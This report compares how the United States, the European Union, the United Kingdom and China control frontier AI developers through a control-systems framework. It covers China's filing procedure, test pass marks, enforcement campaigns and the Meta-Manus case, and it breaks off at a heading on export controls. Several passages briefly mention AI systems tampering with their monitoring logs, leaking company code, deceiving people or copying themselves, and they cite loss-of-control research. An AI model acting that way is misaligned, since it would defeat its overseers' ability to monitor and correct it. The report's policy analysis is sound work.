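# How the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China control frontier AI developers

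## Describing regulation as a control system

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, agencies, tests and company procedures through which governments try to limit harm from the most capable AI models. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, though each law defines that threshold differently. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China each regulate these companies differently. The EU's rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The EU therefore no longer fits a common account in which Western governments rely on what developers disclose and on tests that developers agree to, while China approves AI services before launch and directs the companies behind them.

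The four are awkward to compare by institution because their institutions differ in form, as a Chinese filing procedure, a British testing institute and a European power to fine do. It is easier to compare what each government can find out about a developer and what it can make the developer do. Safety engineers have long had terms for both.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out that vocabulary in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Older methods of accident analysis look for the part that broke and trace the chain of events from there to the accident. Leveson objects that complicated systems can go badly wrong when no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example from the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device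 that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When a ferry carried some of these cars with their engines off, the device worked as designed and disabled them. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a property of a whole system and an accident as a failure to keep that system within a limit, called a *safety constraint*. Examples of safety constraints are "aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart" and, for an AI regulator, "no model gives material help with a biological weapon". A *controller* is anything that tries to keep an activity within the limit, such as a thermostat, a company board or a ministry. Controllers are usually arranged in layers, with orders passing down and information passing up. The whole arrangement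 is a *control structure*.

In Leveson's account, a controller needs a goal, an actuator, feedback and a process model. The goal here is the safety constraint. An *actuator* is a means of changing what the controller controls, and each use of it is a *control action*. *Feedback* is information about the thing being controlled, and a *process model* is the controller's picture of that thing's current state. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current temperature and the target, while an air traffic controller's is enormous. Any process model can be wrong or out of date. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the car-deck doors were shut.

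### One loop, step by step

Suppose an aviation regulator oversees an airliner type with several hundred aircraft in service. Its constraint is that none of them may fly with a fault that could make the crew lose control. Its initial process model is that the type is sound, because the regulator's engineers approved the design and nothing since has contradicted them.

Then mechanics at two airlines find cracks in the same tail hinge. The airlines report the cracks to the manufacturer and the regulator, and those reports are the feedback. The regulator's staff compare the reports, rule out careless maintenance and revise their picture. They now think the fault is probably in the design, so other aircraft probably have it too. The regulator's actuator is its legal power to decide which aircraft may fly. It uses that power to order airlines to ground the type until mechanics have inspected every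 hinge, and this order is the control action. When the inspection results come back, the regulator revises its picture again and either lets the aircraft fly or keeps them grounded until the manufacturer has redesigned the part.

All of this takes time, and aircraft are flying for much of it. A crack may be months old before a scheduled inspection finds it. Reports take days to arrive and longer to interpret. For governments, the slowest step is often making the rules. Leveson's book notes that standards can take years to develop or change, which may leave them behind the technology. A common remedy is to let a lower layer decide, because it sees trouble sooner. For example, an airline can ground its own fleet before the regulator has finished reviewing the reports.

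Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators sent a command to a valve and their instruments indicated that it had moved when it had not, because the instruments were wired to show only that power had been applied. A regulator reading a developer's published safety policy is in a similar position, because the document is good evidence that the company has a policy but much weaker evidence that anyone follows it.

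### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure based on it for finding possible causes of accidents before they occur. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure and ask how each control action in it could produce a hazard. Finally, they work out why that might happen, for example because feedback is bad or nobody carries out a sound order.

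For the third step Leveson and Thomas provide a checklist of four, which they hold to be complete. The examples here are invented.

| How the action is unsafe | Aviation regulator | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Leaves a type with cracked hinges in service | Leaves a dangerous model on the market |
| Given wrongly | Orders a repair that weakens the hinge | Approves a model after a test that missed a dangerous ability |
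| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Grounds the type after the crash | Orders a developer to hold back a model that is already public |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Lifts the grounding before the repair is complete | Lets a restriction lapse while the fault remains |

The last row applies only to actions that have a duration, so it covers a suspension, which can end too early, but not a one-off fine. Whether an action is safe also depends on context. In the handbook's example, an automatic brake command is right when an aircraft has just landed but dangerous during take-off. Similarly, an order to withdraw an AI model can work well if the model runs only on the developer's own computers, but it does little about an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

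Leveson and Thomas also warn against assuming that the diagram shows obedience. A line from regulator to company means that the regulator can give the company orders, but the company may still comply late, comply in part or go to court.

### From the legislature to the model

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* includes a general diagram of a regulated industry. The legislature is at the top and passes laws. Below it are regulators, courts, insurers, industry associations and unions. From that level, regulations, certificates and the threat of penalties go down to company management. Managers turn these into policies and budgets, and engineers turn the policies into designs. In the other direction, managers receive test results, regulators receive incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts, and the legislature receives government reports and holds hearings. The diagram has one chain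 for the firms that build a product and another for those that operate it, because these can be different companies, as with aircraft manufacturers and airlines.

For frontier AI, the chain of control runs from a legislature to a regulator, to a developer's board and executives, to the staff who set a model's training, permissions and monitoring, and then to the model. One company often occupies both of Leveson's columns because it trains the model and also runs it for customers. It also uses the model in its own work, sometimes well before releasing it to the public. A law that applies only once a model is sold to the public may not cover this *internal deployment*.

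The theory allows companies, rather than government, to do most of the controlling. Leveson prefers that company management take responsibility, since it directly controls design, and that government step in where companies are unwilling or unable. In American aviation, manufacturers do most of the safety work and the Federal Aviation Administration checks that they have done it. Such an arrangement depends on the goals of the lower levels fitting those above well enough, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats as a condition of control. The paper also requires the controller to have sufficient capacity, including reaction time and reach, for the disturbances it faces. A regulator with excellent information and clear legal powers could still have too few people to use either.

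AI fits the diagram badly in one respect that doesn't apply to aircraft. A 2026 essay also called *Engineering a Safer World*, by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that an AI system can act on any of the layers above it. It might tamper with the logs a company uses to monitor it. A more ordinary effect is that if AI takes over research work, fewer people are there to blow the whistle.

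### The method inside AI companies

Researchers began applying STPA to frontier developers in some detail in 2025, mostly looking inside the firm. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The paper also distinguishes "AI control", which in AI safety research means safeguards meant to hold even if a model is trying to get round them, from Leveson's "control", which means any constraint on any process. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled prompts that link each part of a control loop to the traits of AI that could break it. They covered only a simple loop and left groups of AI agents and self-modifying systems for later.

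Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) did the work closest to regulation, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They reconstructed a generic developer from public safety frameworks, laws and company reports, then looked for gaps in its oversight of an internal coding agent. Four kinds of control action had no named person or team responsible for them: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the agent. The documents named someone who could widen the agent's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Using STPA, they also identified a case in which the order to shut down the agent comes after the harmful output, because the alert sat in a queue or the company's decision procedure was slow.

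These gaps are in the documents, and the missing people may well exist inside the companies, as Carlucci and colleagues say. They had no operational data with which to check, but an outside regulator often has little more than the same documents to go on. They propose that developers give an auditor regularly updated figures, such as the time from alert to intervention or the volume of AI-written code per human reviewer, and publish a redacted version. Such figures could show that controls were weakening, which a description of the controls would not.

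### Training compute as a legal threshold

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. The main approach has been to count *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The two most important thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach the first in about twelve days and the second in about four months.

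The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses *systemic risk*, its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission may also designate models itself, according to its July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists that order as revoked and the EU threshold as in force.

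Compute is a practical basis for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, which lets a regulator ask for a risk assessment in advance, and because the burden falls on the few companies able to pay for large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes both arguments. But the number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold's exponent. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates for April 2025 of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, respectively.

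A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Developers can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or try many times. *Beyond Training* suggests that this might let a developer get from 10^24 operations of training what would otherwise take 10^26. Neither the EU threshold nor the American one counted that later computation. So *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) seems right to treat compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely.

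A threshold can be thought of as part of a regulator's process model, and it needs updating like the rest. Article 51 of the AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes this necessary. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

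### Five questions about an actuator

The power to act against a developer can differ greatly from one government to another. Five questions help to tell these powers apart.

1. Is it binding? A developer can decline a voluntary test. It can contest a legal order, but ignoring one has a price.
2. At what stage does it bite: training, internal deployment, release or after release? A power that starts at release leaves a model in internal use alone.
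3. How fast is it? The clock should start when the trouble does, since a regulator that can act within a day may take months to hear of the problem.
4. Whom does it reach? Some developers are abroad, some fall below a threshold, and some have already given their model away.
5. Has anyone used it? A power can change behaviour through threat alone. Until a regulator uses it, however, nobody knows how long it takes or whether a developer will obey.

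### Bargaining, capture and politics

Describing regulation as a control system simplifies how government works, because in practice regulators and companies bargain. A developer may withdraw a feature the day before an order would have arrived, and the record then shows that the regulator did not use its actuator, the power to issue orders.

Lobbying is even harder to place. Leveson's diagram puts it among the upward arrows, alongside accident reports, as information for the legislature. By the handbook's test, though, it is a control action, because a lobbyist acts to achieve a goal, which may be to loosen the constraint. If a regulator had been captured, meaning it had come to serve the industry it oversees, the diagram would not show that anything was wrong. As the 2026 essay notes, such a regulator could have adequate information and powers and choose not to use them. A government may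 also deliberately relax a limit for the sake of growth or military advantage, and an analyst who assumes that safety is the goal will record this as a malfunction.

A diagram of a control system depends on who draws it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and people from civil society groups to help map the system around a welfare-eligibility tool in a Dutch city. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal, including the risk that citizens might be unable to contest a wrongful decision. De Troya and colleagues regard the choice of what to include as political. Most of what outsiders know about frontier AI oversight comes from governments and developers, who have their own reasons for what they publish.

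## Approval before release: China's filing and security review

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, regularly publishes the number of generative AI services it has cleared for launch. Its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (November 2026) gives a total of 1,245 at the end of October. Although the procedure is called a "filing" (*bei'an*), a company must wait for the CAC to accept the filing before it launches a service, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

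### Filing, registration and licences

A licence is a permission that a company must obtain before it does something. With a filing, in the usual sense, the company only notifies the authority and carries on meanwhile. China's AI rules also have a lighter procedure called *registration*, for an app or feature that directly uses an already filed model. For example, a travel agency whose booking assistant runs on another company's filed model would register the assistant with the local CAC office. The model's developer needs a filing, which the central CAC completes.

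Several measures make the filing hard to skip. The CAC requires products already online to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, tells companies that build on someone else's foundation model to choose a filed one. Huawei has added a filing check to its app store, according to Xinhua's report on the first phase of the CAC's *Rectifying AI Application Abuses* campaign (July 2026). The campaign also targeted failure to file. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), an entry in a database of digital regulation, classifies the procedure as "authorisation, registration and licensing", which seems accurate.

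The CAC's announcement covers only the services that passed. It omits the number of applications that officials sent back or companies abandoned, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate or see what a refused model looked like. Some of the procedure's effect is probably on those applications, and some on models that companies changed before applying.

### The rules in order, 2022 to 2026

China's regulators first wrote these rules in the algorithm recommendation provisions of March 2022, which covered news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and online shopping. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists duties that have little to do with frontier AI, such as letting users switch off personalised recommendations and not using their habits to charge them unfair prices. But the provisions also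 required companies to file their algorithms and assess their security if their services had "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", the test that still determines who must file. The phrase roughly means that a service can shape what many people think or move them to act together.

The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023. They covered software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and extended algorithm filing to companies that supply it to others. By June the CAC had published a list of 41 companies, including affiliates of ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as TechNode reported in *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023).

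The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force in August 2023. The CAC cites them as the basis for today's generative AI filings, which cover a whole service and the model behind it. Algorithm filing continues as a separate process, so one chatbot can need both filings.

Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry a mark that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms are supposed to check for the hidden mark when users upload content. Unlike filing, which happens once before launch, labelling applies to every output afterwards and depends on companies other than the developer. Compliance has been patchy. *AI Monthly*, published by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC acted against accounts spreading unlabelled AI falsehoods in February 2026 (February 2026 issue). Poor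 labelling was also among the targets of the campaign that began in April.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into a statute passed by the national legislature. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates an article by the law professor Zou Xuegeng that quotes the first paragraph of Article 20. That paragraph commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and "security supervision". Zou reads the amendment as confirming principles already in the deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures. The paragraph gives the filing system firmer political and legal backing but adds no test or duty for developers.

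Regulators have kept adding rules for particular products. Interim measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the CAC's November announcement includes one such service. China still has no general AI law, but its planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, called in July for faster work on one, according to Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (July 2026).

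### One chatbot, from self-assessment to launch

A company that has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public in China must first assess it or hire an outside agency to do so. Under the procedure that TC260 set out in 2024, the assessors record each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. The company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part then sign the report. The legal representative may sign in two of these roles. Signing ties them by name to the report's claims and would make it hard for them to say later that they hadn't known.

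A chatbot can fail a requirement and still be approved. The company can argue that a different measure achieves the same effect, or describe what it has done so far and how it plans to do the rest. The overall conclusion is then that the chatbot "partially" meets the requirements. The document doesn't say how many failures the authorities will tolerate, which leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

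Next, the company submits the report and its other papers to the Zhejiang provincial office of the CAC. The provincial office reviews them first, and the central CAC decides in consultation with other government departments. If they are dissatisfied, the application goes back to the company for correction. If they accept it, the chatbot gets a filing number and appears on the public list. TC260's document sets no deadline for the decision. Because the model cannot be released during the review, the burden of a delay falls on the company. Under a regulator that acts only after release, a delay leaves the public exposed.

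After launch, the company must also monitor what users type, take complaints and keep its tests up to date. Under the 2024 document, companies were to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that followed, lets each company choose the number, provided it tells users.

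The controls are weaker for updates. After an important update, both documents call for a new safety assessment, which companies carry out themselves. The CAC's November announcement records a change to the filed details of only one service in two months, when more than a thousand were on the list. Developers change their models far more often than that, so either most updates do not count as changes to a filing or companies are not reporting them. In both cases, the CAC's information may describe the version it accepted rather than the current one.

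Some extensions do go through the procedure again. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in November 2026 that Apple's AI service had completed a filing to also cover tablets and laptops. Foreign companies that want to serve the Chinese public are subject to the same procedure.

### The security standard and its pass marks

The self-assessment is based on a standard that contains unusually specific numbers. TC260 released the first full version in February 2024 as a technical document. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and its introduction says it supports filing and registration. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so companies may in principle choose not to follow it. However, the authorities use it to judge applications, so few companies that need a filing are likely to ignore it.

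Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image or promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individuals' rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Companies must prepare a bank of test questions that covers all 31, along with two smaller banks for testing when the model declines to answer. The 2024 document sets these tests:

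| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions that it should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
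| Questions that it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 2025 standard keeps the size of the question banks and the pass marks for training data and answers. It requires a separate sample of 4,000 from each type of data, such as text or images, instead of one sample of 4,000 from the whole. The refusal marks are also unchanged, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy. A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of the source's material is illegal or unhealthy.

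The questions that a model should answer, shown in the last row of the table, have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other things. A cautious developer therefore can't meet the standard by programming its chatbot to change the subject whenever politics comes up. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing anything on the list of risks.

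The pass mark for answers is an average across all risks, so a model may give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each of the less heavily weighted risks, and a sample of half the bank would include about ten of them. A model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. That may be tolerable for misleading advertising, but the test would be a poor way to detect a rare and very dangerous ability.

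The standard's list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. The 2024 document does instruct companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for AI that might help with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank or pass mark for any of these. China's separate AI Safety Governance Frameworks cover them in more detail.

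The company writes the test questions, picks the sample, runs the test and marks it, although the authorities can use the standard to do their own checks. The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again. This is sensible, but the model may do worse on questions it hasn't seen than on those it has practised. Updating the question banks monthly reduces this problem somewhat.

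Companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped to draft the 2025 version of the standard, together with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Regulators need the companies' expertise, but involving them also gives developers a say in the pass marks for their own models. In an introductory note to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts whether the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

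### How many services have filed

The number of filings has roughly quadrupled since the end of 2024.

| Date | Filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

All the figures come from the CAC. Digital Policy Alert recorded the 2024 figures, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) recorded the 2025 figures. TMTPost's *988 Generative AI Services Have Completed Filing* (2026) and Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing* (2026) carried the June and August notices.

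In September and October 2026 the CAC completed 133 filings, an average of just over two a day, including weekends and a long national holiday. Provincial offices do part of the work, but the load is uneven. Beijing accounted for 30% of the country's filed models in January, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026). Even with the provincial offices' help, central officials seem unlikely to examine each model at length at that pace. Registrations, which don't need to go to central officials, are growing faster, with 224 in the same two months.

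Very few of these services can be frontier models. Providers have to file when they offer a service to the public, and the standard has no threshold for training compute like those in EU and American rules. A small public chatbot therefore has to go through the procedure even though a far larger model kept in the laboratory does not. This choice makes sense for a government worried about what people read, because China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

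### Enforcement campaigns

The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns, in which it tells local offices to pursue chosen targets for several months. The first phase of the 2026 campaign on AI began in April and targeted unfiled and unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Xinhua reported that by early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and AI agents), dealt with 26,000 accounts and removed over six million pieces of content.

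Guangdong's local office sent inspectors to companies and summoned managers for talks, while Zhejiang's had developers improve their models' ability to judge meaning and rerun tests frequently. Xinhua presents the developers it names as examples of cooperation. It reports, for instance, that MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. This is one of the few items in the report that resemble the work of Western frontier-safety teams.

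The second phase turned to people's use of AI to fake disaster footage, impersonate others, and produce violent or vulgar material and content harmful to children. According to Xinhua's September 2026 report, 5.61 million items were removed, 49,000 accounts punished and more than 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. Six of the seven kinds of case the report describes involve people posting AI-made content on social media, including accounts that had rewritten the plots of classic novels for clicks. The seventh involves services whose AI agents produced sexual material. Services that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

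So the CAC has real powers over public services and uses them on a large scale. The numbers are less informative about frontier developers, because neither report gives the number of products that lacked a filing or names a leading developer that had to withdraw a model. The counts also measure what officials did, so a larger figure could mean stricter enforcement or more violations.

### Four cases at the boundary

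The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. TC260's definition of a generative AI service has the same limit. Much falls outside this scope, including four kinds of model.

A company does not have to file a model that it uses only in its own work. It could train a model much more capable than any public one and have it write code and run experiments for months, without filing anything with the CAC until it wanted to launch the model. It is less clear whether a company must file before selling access to other businesses. TC260 counts programmable interfaces as a way of providing a service, and a customer that builds a public product on one needs the underlying model to be filed. But if every customer uses the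 model internally, it is doubtful whether the service is offered to the "public" at all.

Research models are outside the rules for the same reason, however capable they are. A university can train a model, test it and publish a paper about it. But if it puts a demonstration online for the public to try, the rules apply if the demonstration could influence opinion or mobilise people, as a general-purpose chatbot almost certainly could.

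A Chinese company also does not have to file a service that it offers only abroad. "Abroad" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, because the Chinese term for "within the borders" excludes them, according to a translator's note to TC260's document. The 2025 standard defines a service as one for "the public" and leaves out "within the borders", but a recommended standard cannot widen the scope of the Measures it supports. Other laws may still apply to the company, including China's controls on technology exports.

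The filing rules are hardest to apply to open-weight releases. Publishing a model's parameters is not obviously a service, because the developer supplies a file and other people generate the content. But many developers also run a chatbot on the same model, and the chatbot needs a filing. Chinese companies that build public products on the downloaded model are also subject to the rules. The filing system therefore covers much of an open-weight model's use inside China, but through these services rather than the release itself.

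The CAC has less control over models whose parameters are free to download than over AI services that run on phones. Ten services that run on the handset completed filings between July and October 2026. The 2025 standard requires users to activate such a service through official channels, and the developer must filter its output, keep safety logs and send patches when the phone is online. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these controls. The CAC can act against files hosted in China, and it took down nine open-source datasets in the first phase of its 2026 campaign, but it can't act against copies already on computers abroad.

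## Direction by party and state: China's levers outside the filing system

China's filing system does not cover models in internal use or services offered only abroad, but the authorities can control the companies that make them in other ways. They can take a stake in a company, influence who runs it, decide what money and chips it gets, and tell its managers what to do. *Direction* means control by these methods.

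A published rule sets the same test for every company in a class, and companies can read it in advance. Direction applies to a particular company or person, often in private. Many Chinese measures mix the two, because a published regulation may give officials so much discretion that companies learn what it requires only when officials apply it.

### Who directs whom

The Chinese Communist Party sets policy through commissions of senior leaders, and the ministries carry it out. The two most important commissions for AI are the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which covers the internet and data, and the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, which covers research and technological self-reliance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a government regulator and the cyberspace commission's office, so its requests can carry the party's authority on matters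 that no CAC regulation covers.

On the government side, the State Council, China's cabinet, sits above the ministries and the local governments.

| Body | Main levers over AI developers |
|---|---|
| State Council | National plans and regulations, including rules on leaving the country |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Investment planning, review of foreign acquisitions |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy, including domestic chips |
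| Science ministry | Research programmes, a joint role in technology export controls |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls, joint leadership of foreign investment review |
| Ministry of State Security | Counter-espionage |
| CAC | Filings, data and network security, party instructions |
| Local governments | Investment funds, subsidised computing |

Much of the direction passed down this structure is encouragement. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes the 15th Five-Year Plan as a central guide to policy through 2030. The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, which the law firm HSF Kramer summarises, call for an "intelligent economy" by 2035. A manufacturing plan, which Georgetown University's research centre CSET translated, sets numerical targets for officials, such as 1,000 high-level AI agents for industry.

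Local governments supply some of developers' funding. In March 2025, for example, state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the model developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A local government that owns part of a developer can ask more of it than a regulator can, but it also wants the company to grow.

### Party committees and one-per-cent shareholdings

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law obliges firms to accommodate its activities. In state-owned companies the party committee takes part in major decisions. In private ones its formal role is weaker, and its influence depends largely on which managers belong to it.

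In an unusually public case in April 2018, the authorities ordered ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, to close a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen party work inside the company and to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The order came from outside the company, and strengthening its party organisation was part of the remedy. Outsiders rarely learn whether a company's party committee has changed a decision about an AI model.

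Small state shareholdings are easier to trace because they appear in company registers. In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, including a fund that the CAC had helped to establish, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 1% vote would ordinarily carry little influence, but a director sees internal papers and can object before the company acts, so the seat gives the state both feedback and a way to intervene. ByteDance says that the stake has no bearing on its business outside China. A similar shareholding in an Alibaba subsidiary became public in 2023. Both subsidiaries dealt in online media, so these cases are better evidence of control over content than of control over model training.

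### Guidance on chips

In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers prefer, over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed that chip for China to comply with American export controls. Two months later the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The CAC, an internet regulator, was thus deciding what hardware private companies could buy without publishing a rule.

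Such guidance can slow a frontier developer by affecting its supply of hardware. In August 2025 the same newspaper reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, returned to Nvidia's chips for training and delayed the launch. The authorities apparently wanted to reduce China's dependence on American suppliers, and the delay was a side effect.

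### Travel limits on AI staff

Some AI engineers at private companies have long had to report foreign trips to the authorities, according to a Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore carried in May 2026. Under a new restriction, leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before they go, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Bloomberg's sources were anonymous.

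By late September the requirement also applied to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to a second Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. It was not a general ban, and nobody outside the system seemed to know how many families it covered.

Meanwhile, the State Council had published exit rules that took effect on 15 September. They let the authorities stop citizens who break technology export rules from leaving the country, if the breach may endanger China's industrial or technological security. This power is narrower than the approval requirement, which applies even to engineers accused of no wrongdoing. But the authorities may apply the rules more broadly over time. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the relevant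 offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

These limits keep knowledge in China but don't restrict what the engineers build there. They could also backfire, since an ambitious engineer might emigrate before becoming important enough to need permission.

### Meta and Manus

The best publicly documented Chinese intervention concerns Manus, a maker of AI agents with roots in Wuhan and Beijing. In the summer of 2025, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and shut down its operations in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

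The commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. During the inquiry, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. On 27 April an office of the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. It didn't name Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* pointed out, and it referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company. The law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reads "project" as a sign that officials were looking past the Singapore paperwork to the underlying Chinese business.

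The order had a legal basis in foreign investment measures that took effect in 2021. Under these measures, a review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days and can run longer in special circumstances (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). If officials prohibit a deal, they may require the parties to restore the situation that preceded it. Officials had looked at other tools first. O'Melveny notes that export controls and data rules cannot undo a change of ownership, and that a merger review would have needed evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation. The investment measures required neither. Zhou thinks the likely motives were concern about losing AI technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and irritation at the move to Singapore.

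Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported that on 11 August Manus announced it would become independent again and warned that some users might lose data. The founders were back in charge by the start of September, but the company's ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentioned talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

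O'Melveny calls this the first completed deal that China has ordered the parties to unwind under the 2021 measures. A Singapore company and its American owner both obeyed, which is good evidence that China's orders can reach companies abroad. The case is weaker evidence that China can act quickly, because the order came three and a half months after the assessment began, by which time Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. The separation took about another three and a half months. China can order shares returned and data deleted, but it can't undo what Meta's engineers learned before the separation.

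### The proposal to control AI exports

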